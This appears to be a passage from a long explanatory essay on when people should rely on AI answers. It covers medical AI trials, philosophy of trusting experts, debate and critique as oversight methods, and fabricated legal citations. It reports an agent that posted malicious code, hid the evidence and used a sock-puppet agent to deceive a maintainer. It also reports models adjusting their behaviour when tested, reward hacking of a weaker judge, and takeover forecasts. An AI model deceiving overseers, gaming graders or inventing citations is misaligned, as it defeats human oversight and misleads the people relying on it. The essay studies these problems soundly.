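The first and last rows give the share of cases solved, and the middle two give average marks. In all four, doctors did better with the model than without it, though the gain in the GPT-4 trial could be due to chance. The model alone always scored highest, but its lead over the assisted doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial was not significant. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reports the same ranking in six other clinical settings, with 8,723 judgments by individual clinicians. It also reports a counterexample from programming, where the agent alone passed 0.67% of tasks, people alone 18.89% and both together 31.11%. As in the older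 experiments, the combination did best where people were better than the AI.

The doctors in the kidney trial relied on GPT-5 too little. On 178 occasions a doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, but the doctor switched to the right answer in only 85 of them. Of 69 answers that were right at first, just one became wrong after a wrong suggestion. Similarly, physicians in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors after seeing the AI's advice.

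Wrong AI answers sometimes mislead doctors. Sánchez cites experiments in which accuracy fell sharply when the AI was wrong, and one in which even physicians trained in using AI followed its mistakes. A doctor who defers more to a model will benefit more from its right answers but also follow more of its mistakes, so deferring makes sense only if the model has a good record on similar cases.

The models probably did better in these trials than they would with real patients. A written case collects the relevant facts around a single diagnosis, while a real patient may forget to mention a symptom, and a doctor can examine the patient or order another test. The results are a good reason to take a model's diagnosis seriously, but weaker evidence that it could run a clinic.

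### Trials with patients

In breast screening, AI has improved the results of people who kept the final decision. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or screening with AI. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored every mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas, and only mammograms that scored 10 went to two radiologists.

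Sánchez reports detection rates of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The extra cancers might have been harmless, so Gommers and colleagues also counted interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so screening with AI was at least not meaningfully worse. It caught 80.5% of cancers instead of 73.8%, with the same rate of false alarms. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer. It also had no group in which the software decided alone, so it can't show how much the remaining radiologist contributed.

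*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a language model in 16 Kenyan clinics. The staff were clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and often have no senior doctor to consult. The researchers randomly assigned 103 of them to work with or without the model, which read their notes and raised alerts. The trial followed more than 9,000 patients for 14 days.

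Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the model and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but this could be due to chance. Experts rated the officers' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the model, which cost about four cents per patient.

An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts. It rated the model's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, yet the officers followed the advice fully in only 195. In 716 cases the panel judged the officer's decision on whether to follow the advice unjustified. At least 634 of these involved advice the panel had approved, so most of the mistakes were probably failures to act on good advice. Few patients came to harm within two weeks, presumably because most illnesses in primary care get better anyway.

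*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) used hospital records to follow nearly 400 radiologists reading over 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs after their hospitals introduced an AI system. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first and 12% by the second year. Some still rejected half, while others accepted nearly all. The effect of giving the radiologist the last word therefore depended on who was on duty.

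When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, both they and the AI found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. This suggests many of the overrides were wrong, although treatment may have dissolved some real clots by then. Patient mortality didn't change after the system was introduced, even though each radiologist read many more scans.

### Chatbots and people with symptoms

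The patient usually has the last word on a chatbot's medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios describing symptoms and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

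Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversation with participants, they mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of cases, and participants included one in their final answers less than 34.5% of the time. The control group, which did not use the chatbots, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition and did about equally well at choosing what to do. People therefore did no better with a chatbot than without one.

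In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important facts. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the reply. The models typically suggested about two conditions. Only a third of the suggestions were right, and participants were little better than chance at picking those out. The models also made serious errors. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

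Those models are now old, and current ones may produce better questions and more consistent advice. But a better model can't use a symptom that nobody mentions. Somebody asking about their health should describe everything they have noticed before suggesting a cause, and ask what other details would help. To find out whether this works, developers should test it with real people, since Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients did better than human participants.

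### Reasons to keep a person in charge anyway

An organisation may accept somewhat lower accuracy so that someone is responsible. A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis can hold a named doctor to account, and the doctor could lose their licence. Sánchez notes that once an algorithm contributes to the decision, accountability spreads across its developers, the hospital and the user.

The law may also require a person to have the last word. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight, including the ability to interpret a system's output, intervene and override it. But a specialist doesn't have to confirm every result everywhere. Sánchez describes an American trial of software that screens people with diabetes for eye disease with no specialist reading the images at the point of care. Among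 900 people, it caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without the disease, which met the regulator's targets.

Some decisions depend on what people want as well as on what is true. A model may be better than any surgeon at estimating that an operation has a 70% chance of success, but only the patient can decide whether that chance is worth three months of recovery. The surgeon can accept the model's estimate and leave the choice to the patient. A surgeon who lowers the estimate because the patient seems reluctant is mistaking a preference for evidence about whether the operation will succeed.

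The person may also have information the model wasn't given, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example of predicting whether a man will go to the movies. Someone has to notice that the fact matters, and they need the authority to act on it when there is no time to add it to the question and ask again.

Human review can be worthwhile even if it makes everyday decisions less accurate, because the reviewer may prevent a rare disaster. Suppose that over 10,000 decisions a reviewer makes 100 more ordinary mistakes than the model would have made alone, each of which wastes an hour, and the model makes one catastrophic error that would waste 1,000 hours. A reviewer with a 50% chance of catching that error saves 500 hours on average and loses 100, so the review is well worth having. The review breaks even if the chance is 10%, and at 5% it does more harm than good because it saves only 50 hours on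 average.

### Review that only looks like a safeguard

Mitchell and colleagues argue that having a human overseer does not make oversight reliable. People tend to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own, and users who have to approve one action after another stop reading what they approve. Overseers' skills and vigilance can also fade as they use the system. The European rules list what overseers must be able to do, but Mitchell and colleagues complain that governance frameworks contain little about whether people can realistically do it. They conclude that developers should design systems around the needs of reviewers, for example by adding deliberate pauses before important decisions.

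A reviewer who sees one case at a time may also be unable to spot a fault that affects thousands. Sánchez cites a hospital system for predicting sepsis. When outside researchers tested it, it ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Doctors had been using the system without discovering the problem, which the researchers found by comparing many predictions with what happened to the patients.

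Responsibility is also a weaker reason to give a person the last word if that person could not have found the error. Blaming the reviewer doesn't protect the next patient, and it puts too little blame on the people who chose and tested the model. Those people had access to the record of its errors, so it is fairer to hold them responsible for its accuracy and the reviewer responsible for what a reviewer can check.

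There is still a case for giving a person the final say where that person catches enough errors. An employer can test this by adding known mistakes to the reviewer's queue, including a few disastrous ones, and counting how many the reviewer catches. The employer also needs to count the right answers the reviewer rejects, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted mistake.

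### Arrangements that can work

Having the person answer before seeing the AI's opinion keeps the two opinions independent, but the evidence that it improves the final decision is mixed. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% overall and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

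When people answer before seeing the model's answer, they become attached to their own. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues studied 330 clinicians and found that this attachment limited the benefit of AI advice, especially in reading MRI scans. Answering first makes most sense when the person is about as good as the model. If the model is much better, the person should start from its answer and look for specific reasons to change it.

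The model should also answer without seeing the person's opinion. Everett and colleagues told their model to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's assessment, but found signs that the doctor's answers influenced it anyway. Leaving the person's answer out of the prompt is safer than asking the model to ignore it.

**The model handles the clear cases.** MASAI used a cautious version of this approach, in which one radiologist still read even the low-scoring mammograms. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a bolder proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher. In a study of 227 radiologists, his team's AI outperformed most of them, but seeing its output did not make them more accurate on average because they gave it too little weight. Its advice helped when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and did harm when the AI was unsure. Rajpurkar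 therefore suggests that the AI read the cases it is confident about and doctors read the rest, seeing its advice only when they are uncertain.

This depends on a score that separates easy cases from hard ones, and GPT-5-mini's confidence did not do that. The mammography software has a much better record. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that, in a Norwegian study, an older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. But each version gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, so a low score does not guarantee that a patient is free of cancer. Before an organisation stops reviewing the "clear" group, it should measure how many serious cases fall into that group, and it should measure again after each update.

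A person can also supervise a model live without redoing its work. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), an AI system interviewed patients at a clinic before their appointments while a person watched, ready to step in. The supervisor never had to stop a conversation for safety. This result is encouraging about the AI, but it doesn't show whether the supervisor would have noticed a dangerous conversation in time.

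**The person overrides only on named grounds.** The reviewer has to give a reason from a short list, and a feeling that the answer is wrong isn't enough. Reasonable grounds include a relevant fact the model didn't have, a failed check (such as a total that doesn't add up), and a choice that depends on the wishes of the person affected. The Kenyan results suggest such a rule could help, since the officers often set aside good advice. But the trial left them free to ignore the model, so it didn't test this kind of rule.

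The list should change as results come in. Suppose the insurance clerk overrules the model on 40 yes-or-no claims in a year. In 15 of them, the clerk had a document that the model hadn't seen, and was right 12 times. In the other 25, the model's decision just seemed wrong to the clerk, who was right eight times.

| Ground for overriding | Overrides | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net gain |
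|---|---|---|---|---|
| A document the model hadn't seen | 15 | 12 | 3 | +9 |
| The decision seemed wrong | 25 | 8 | 17 | −9 |

Overall, the overrides didn't increase the number of claims decided correctly, but keeping only the first kind would have added nine. The clerk's hunches were still useful, because the model had made real errors on eight of those 25 claims, a far higher rate than on an ordinary batch. The office could have the clerk send such claims to a colleague for a closer look instead of changing the decision on a hunch alone.

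If one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, the rule for overruling the model can be stricter in one direction. A nurse might be free to send a patient to hospital when the model advises staying at home, but need a doctor's agreement to keep a patient at home when the model advises hospital. This adds some unnecessary hospital visits, but it prevents a nurse from mistakenly overruling a correct warning alone.

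## Relying on answers that nobody available can check

A model is most useful to people who know much less than it does, but they are also the least able to judge its answers. A good physicist can catch many of a model's mistakes in physics. A patient with a rare disease may benefit far more from a model that outperforms every doctor within reach, but may be unable to tell a sound recommendation from a dangerous one that reads just as well. As models improve, more people will be in the patient's position.

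Sometimes the user can't check an answer but someone else could. For example, a tenant may be unable to judge a model's answer about housing law, but a solicitor could check it in an hour. The cost of checking is then the solicitor's fee, and the tenant can use the ordinary decision rule.

No human can check some other answers in time. If a river is rising and a model calculates that a dam will hold overnight, engineers may need a week to confirm it. Nobody will know for decades whether a diet that a model recommends today prevents dementia.

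Some questions, such as whether a town should pay for a library or a swimming pool, have no agreed standard of correctness, and more time and expertise won't produce one. A model can estimate how many people would use each, but the residents have to decide how much they value reading and swimming.

### Believing without having the evidence

People faced this problem long before computers. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could investigate any one of them, but he doesn't have time to investigate them all.

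Hardwig argues that a layperson can rationally believe an expert without being able to follow the expert's reasons or see why they are good. The layperson needs good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons, which means having evidence that the expert has done the necessary inquiry. Hardwig also thinks it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself, because someone who insisted on judging everything independently would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. For example, he advises patients who get conflicting medical opinions against reading up a little and making their own diagnosis.

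Hardwig holds that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert show that the expert knows the subject but are not evidence for the claim itself. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* replies that they are evidence for the claim. Someone deciding what to do doesn't need to settle this dispute, because deferring can be rational on either view.

Hardwig's argument is harder to apply to a model, because he requires that a chain of authority end with someone who has the evidence. When a family doctor relies on a cardiologist who relies on a clinical trial, the chain ends with the researchers who ran the trial. A model's recommendation may be based on the same trial, a forum post or no source. So it makes sense to ask the model what its answer is based on, and whether a qualified person could trace it to a source.

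Hardwig also accepts that someone cannot rationally defer to experts without some way of finding out who they are. A user who cannot judge a model's answer therefore needs some way to judge the model itself.

### How a novice can judge an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two experts disagree and can't become an expert in time to settle the matter. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice could use to decide which expert to trust: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

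When two experts disagree, a novice who can't follow their arguments can still notice that one answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman considers this some evidence of greater expertise, but warns that a quick, smooth reply may show only debating skill. A smooth reply from a model is almost no evidence of expertise, so the user does better to look for claims in its argument that can be checked without expertise. If advice about planning permission assumes that a house stands in a conservation area, the owner can look that up.

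Agreement counts only if the experts are at least partly independent. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he does, so that a thousand of them are no more convincing than the guru alone. In terms of probability, a second expert's agreement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by

P(second agrees, if the first is right) / P(second agrees, if the first is wrong).

A blind follower agrees whether the first model is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The table applies this to a yes-or-no question where both answers initially seem equally likely and the first model is right 90% of the time.

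| Second model | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the first | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Shares many of its mistakes | 95% | 60% | 93% |
| Fully independent | 90% | 10% | 99% |

Models from different companies are probably closest to the middle row, because they learn from much of the same text. In *When experts disagree*, Coady denies that Goldman's principle about dependent experts holds in general. One case that supports Coady is a follower who chose the guru carefully, since that choice is some evidence that the guru is reliable. But it is little evidence about a particular question that the follower never examined.

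People can judge human experts partly by their degrees and licences. The nearest equivalents for models are benchmark scores and reports from outside evaluators. A medical licence is some evidence of a doctor's competence across a whole field, whereas a benchmark score covers only the tasks in the test and the version of the model tested. Appraisers can also lack the expertise to judge an answer, as the physicists did when GPT-6 Astra's answers proved better than their own.

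Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs to show how interests can distort findings. Studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for studies sponsored by drug companies. An AI model has no financial interests, but its developer wants to sell it and often publishes its test results. Goldman thinks biases shared by a whole field are the hardest for novices to detect. If developers train their models in similar ways, the models could share a bias, such as a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

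Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice has. A novice can check some of an expert's answers later, even without being able to judge them when they were given. Only a specialist can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Likewise, a driver who knows nothing about engines can tell whether a mechanic's repair worked. Users can build such records faster for a model than for a person, because they can ask it hundreds of questions in an afternoon.

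*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that novices can reliably reach better-justified judgments by assessing the experts. That seems right when novices assess arguments and credentials, which they can easily misread. The doubt is weaker when they assess a long record of visible successes, as long as the new question is like the old ones.

### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

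Suppose a model's calculations were right for 97 of 100 dams whose fate is now known, and an engineer wants to rely on its calculation for tonight's dam. The inference needs three premises:

1. The old questions resemble the new one in subject and difficulty.
2. The record includes the failures.
3. The model works in the same way whether or not anybody can check it.

The first premise often fails because the same things that make a question hard also keep people from checking the answer. OpenAI's agents, for example, succeeded less often on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours than on those that would take two to four. The engineer can sort the 100 dams by difficulty and see whether the model's accuracy falls as they get harder. If the model got all of the 70 simplest right and 27 of the 30 hardest, 90% is a better starting estimate for a hard case than 97%, and the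 estimate should be lower still for a dam unlike any of the 100. But the difficulty of a question for people is an unreliable guide to its difficulty for a model. Some answers are uncheckable only because they involve more arithmetic than a person can do in a night, which a model may be able to do easily.

A model's track record can easily leave out its failures. The model behind OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts made no progress on most of its problems, so someone who knew only the published results would greatly overestimate its chance of solving the next problem. Users can make the same mistake if they remember the advice that worked and forget the rest.

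The third premise is safe for a pocket calculator but less so for a language model. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports a warning by AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that models can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator wants. This might make little difference to a calculation about a dam, but it matters more if the user wants to know whether the model would admit a mistake that nobody could discover.

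A model's track record can also measure the wrong thing. *"Messy" tasks vs. hard-to-verify tasks* reports that models were useful for feedback on a complex philosophical essay, but concludes that this probably doesn't show they are good at tasks whose success is hard to verify. A writer's reaction to a suggestion is complicated but easy to observe, so a model can learn to make suggestions that seem reasonable without learning to make essays more useful to readers. A record of advice that pleased users is therefore much weaker evidence than a record of advice that worked.

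### Training that rewards looking right

Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, regard the method as a temporary fix because it rewards a model for getting a high score rather than for helping people. Once a model knows more than the people rating it, an answer that merely looks right can score as well as one that is right.

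Christiano gave an example from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. As Field recounts it, an agent running on Claude posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub to complete a task, then hid the evidence from the software's maintainer. It also created a second agent that posed as a user and helped persuade the maintainer that the request was reasonable. The model got past a human check by influencing the person doing the checking, though a single test case doesn't show how often models mislead people who ask them for advice.

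*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, meaning that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and nobody could stop them. If development continues as fast as possible, he puts the chance at "something like a coin flip". In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than 1%. These forecasts depend on further assumptions about how fast models will improve and what goals they will have. A user deciding whether to follow a model's advice needs only the first part of his argument, that training can reward a model for convincing its grader.

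Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems and used a weaker model to judge its answers. They had the correct answers but kept them out of the training. As training continued, the judge's marks rose while the share of right answers fell. Someone who saw only the marks would have thought the model was still improving.

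The opposing view is that people already rely on instruments and specialists because they have long been reliable across varied tasks. A pilot in cloud can't check the height by eye but trusts the altimeter because altimeters have a good record. Doctors, too, have some incentive to impress patients who can't judge their work, yet it would be foolish to avoid them for that reason. A model that has been right about law, chemistry and engine repair for years has arguably earned the same trust, whatever its training rewarded.

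The comparison with an altimeter is weak, because altimeters aren't trained to satisfy pilots. The comparison with doctors is better, but bad treatment eventually shows up in sick patients, and other doctors can recognise it. How far a model's record applies to answers nobody available can check therefore depends on how it learned the skill. If it learned physics from problems with definite answers, being right was the most dependable way to score well, so its record is good evidence of how well it will do on a harder calculation. If it learned to give business advice from people's ratings, its record may mainly show that people like its advice.

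### Debate before a weaker judge

One proposal for helping people judge a stronger model is to have two models argue for opposite answers. Its supporters hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in experiments with 507 people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Each question offered one true and one false statement about a little-known scientific or technical development, such as mirror life. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true statement and another for the false one, in three short turns each. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief about the topic.

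Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants questioned a single model that argued for one of the statements, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that somebody consulting one chatbot is in much the same position as this second group. But the single model had to defend the false statement half the time, whereas a chatbot normally gives the answer it rates as most likely, so the experiment makes ordinary chatbot advice look worse than it is.

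An accuracy of 57.6% is also not much better than tossing a coin. In a combined sample of people who had read debates, 61% were right overall, but the figure was 75% among the roughly one in four who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100. When several people's votes were combined and weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting groups discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further, so a committee using this method should have its members read the arguments and vote separately.

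Debate helped weaker models less reliably than it helped people. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. Both models already answered most questions correctly without debate, so it had less room to help them.

Rhetoric can also sway people's judgments. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates between models about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. These devices moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers had kept only debates in which the device swayed at least one AI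 judge, so ordinary debates may mislead people less. However, training a model to win debates would reward it for finding such devices.

### Critiques written by another model

A full debate may be unnecessary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming problems and visual puzzles, and a weaker model judge whether each solution was correct. In some trials, a critic first accepted or rejected the solution and gave reasons. Neither the solver nor the critic had to defend a position it had judged false, unlike the debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiment.

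The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models, raising the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points. The scores gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, and they rose mainly because the judges accepted fewer wrong ones. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique provided most of the benefit.

In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked much less once they had a critique to read, and took the critic's opinion as evidence. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests asking the critic for claims the user can test. Even a user who can't read code can try an input that is supposed to crash the program, while "This program is unreliable" is just another opinion to trust.

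Critiques can also improve training. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic rewarded for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong, accuracy no longer collapsed as training continued. The critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, closing about 45% of the gap to the 77.3% reached when training used the correct answers.

This worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In early runs, the critic learned to write longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for complicated objections. According to Patel, Christiano thinks better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

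### Other partial checks

A second model can work out the answer by a different route. For example, one model might calculate from a dam's design drawings while another estimates from how the dam behaved in earlier floods. Even if they agree, both may have used a water level from the same broken gauge, so an engineer should look for inputs that the two routes share.

Using different models also helps. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges read debates and then discuss them. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of mixed models, but not in panels of copies of one model. Among the copies, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. The reverse was true in mixed panels, though they were still wrong more than a third of the time after discussion.

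**Questions with known answers** Someone with 200 questions whose answers they can't check can mix in 20 whose answers they know. If the model gets five of the 20 wrong, its other answers probably contain many errors too. Even if it gets all 20 right, its error rate could still be about 15%, by the rule of three. The known questions may also be easier than the rest, because somebody managed to answer them, and a model may recognise a textbook example as a test. The best test questions come from the user's own work and have answers that became known only recently.

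When nobody can check a model's advice, the user can ask the model what should happen soon if the advice is right, record its probability for each event, and score the forecasts later. A common score is the average of (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A model that gives 80% to each of ten events, eight of which happen, scores 0.16, while always saying 50% would score 0.25. Nobody has to understand the model's reasoning, and the model can't have seen the answers in training. But ten events are too few to rule out luck, and a model that is good at predicting next month's sales may still be wrong about where a company should be in ten years.

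### Limiting the damage from a wrong answer

None of these methods makes an uncheckable answer safe to accept, so the user should also consider what would happen if it were wrong. In the dam case, residents who stay could die if the model is wrong, while leaving unnecessarily means an uncomfortable night before they can return home in the morning. They should therefore leave even if the model is 97% likely to be right that the dam will hold.

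A small trial can make an uncheckable answer partly checkable. Suppose a model recommends a new soil treatment for an orchard with 40 rows of trees. The grower can't assess the chemistry but thinks there is a 90% chance the advice is right. If so, the treatment earns an extra £500 per row each year, but if the advice is wrong, the trees die, at a loss of £8,000 per row.

The grower could treat two rows and wait a year before treating the other 38. If the advice is right, waiting costs £500 on each of those rows, or £17,100 on average after allowing for the 10% chance that there was nothing to gain. If the advice is wrong, waiting saves £8,000 a row, or £30,400 on average. In general, if *p* is the chance that the advice is right, a trial that reveals the truth is worth the delay when

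(1 − *p*) × loss avoided > *p* × gain postponed.

If *p*, the chance that the answer is right, is 90%, the expected loss exceeds the expected gain when the loss is more than nine times the gain, and here it is 16 times. If *p* is 80%, the loss only has to be more than four times the gain. Somebody who can't check an answer usually can't estimate *p* well either, which is another reason to try the advice on a small scale first.

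Testing two rows won't reveal every problem. If the treatment kills one row in ten, there is an 81% chance that both survive. The grower could expand from two rows to eight and then to 20, stopping at the first sign of harm. But some harm may appear only after several years, or only when every orchard in the valley uses the treatment.

Monitoring works best if the grower decides beforehand what to measure and which result would end the trial. The grower should leave some rows untreated for comparison, since a good summer could make a useless treatment look successful. The grower or a neighbour should do the counting, because a model's account of how its own advice turned out may explain away a failure that nobody else can recognise.

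Some decisions, such as releasing a genetically modified insect into the wild, can't be tested first or undone later. A model's recommendation alone is a poor reason to go ahead with one when waiting would do little harm. But waiting can also do irreversible harm. A patient who will die within weeks, and whose doctors have nothing left to offer, may reasonably try a treatment that only a model recommends.

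## What goes wrong when answers are used unchecked

Legal citations are among the easiest of a model's answers to check, because each one identifies a specific decision that a lawyer can look up in about a minute. Judges and opponents can look it up too, so a false citation is likely to embarrass whoever files it. Even so, Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports more than 800 court decisions about licensed lawyers who filed AI-fabricated material.

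### Invented cases

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury claim against an airline, described in Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research because their legal database subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions, and their filing cited at least six cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the cases, the claimant's lawyers submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had defended the fake cases instead of correcting the record.

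A model invents a legal case for the same reason that it guesses a birthday, and the invented case has a plausible name, court and date. Anyone who looks up the reference will find either nothing or a different case. Asking ChatGPT for copies of the cases did not verify the citations, because ChatGPT had produced those too.

Models have improved since then, but unevenly. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight versions of ChatGPT, each once the free default, on 92 legal drafting tasks. About 25% of the citations from the earliest versions were invented or attached the wrong name to a reference. This fell to 1.23% for a version from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors are independent, a brief with ten citations has a 49% chance of containing at least one bad citation at the 6.57% rate, and about a 12% chance at the 1.23% rate.

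Looking up the ten citations in a brief takes perhaps ten minutes, which costs about $42 if a lawyer's time is worth $250 an hour. At that rate, the lookups cover their cost if they prevent one $5,000 fine in every 120 briefs.

In England, a senior crown prosecutor cited an invented case three times in her written reasons for continuing to prosecute a child. She wrote the reasons in April 2026, and the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026). The child's lawyers discovered the problem in October, after the prosecution service sent them the document. The prosecutor then said she had meant a real case from 2009. According to Rose's *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (2026), the judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but found that the error did not affect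 the outcome.

The judgment doesn't explain where the citation came from, though the Guardian understands it was an AI answer to an internet search. The prosecution service says its staff must check AI output, according to the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес (*Прецедент, якого не існує*, 2026). The superior who gave confirmation evidently didn't look up the case. A second person's approval adds little protection unless that person knows which checks to repeat.

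### What the case counts show

Charlotin's database has grown quickly. The table's figures come from his page, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) and Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

| Date | Decisions listed |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | 712 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
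| October 2026 | 2,203 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The database mainly lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material, so it leaves out invented cases that nobody noticed or that no court mentioned in a decision. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of filings written with AI, which nobody knows.

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 documented American cases of AI hallucinations with roughly 40 million court cases filed since January 2023, or about one in 42,000. That rate makes the problem look rarer than it is for people who use AI, because many of the 40 million cases presumably involved no AI, and many must have ended before anyone wrote a brief with citations.

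Robert reports that the quarterly count of cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits better models and tools, and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem overall. But some of the fall may come from delays in finding cases. The database listed 712 cases at the end of December 2025, and by November 2026 it had 944 from before 2026 (the total minus the 2026 cases), about a third more. If the third-quarter count also grows by a third, it will reach about 500.

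The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools (Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts*, 2026). In one, a junior solicitor had quoted a statute that does not exist. A tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee, which uses broader criteria and covers the whole United Kingdom over several years, had reached 100 confirmed or suspected incidents by October (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). About 64% involved people representing themselves and 18% involved lawyers, but Lee warns that these shares don't show which group makes more mistakes.

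Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms had 25 or fewer lawyers. Small firms make up much of the profession, so they would account for many of the cases even if they were no more careless than large ones.

### Four mistakes and what catches them

The Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes American court records, lists four kinds of mistake in AI's legal work. Hicks matches each with a check:

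| Mistake | What catches it |
|---|---|
| Fake citation | Looking it up |
| Real case that doesn't support the point | Reading the case |
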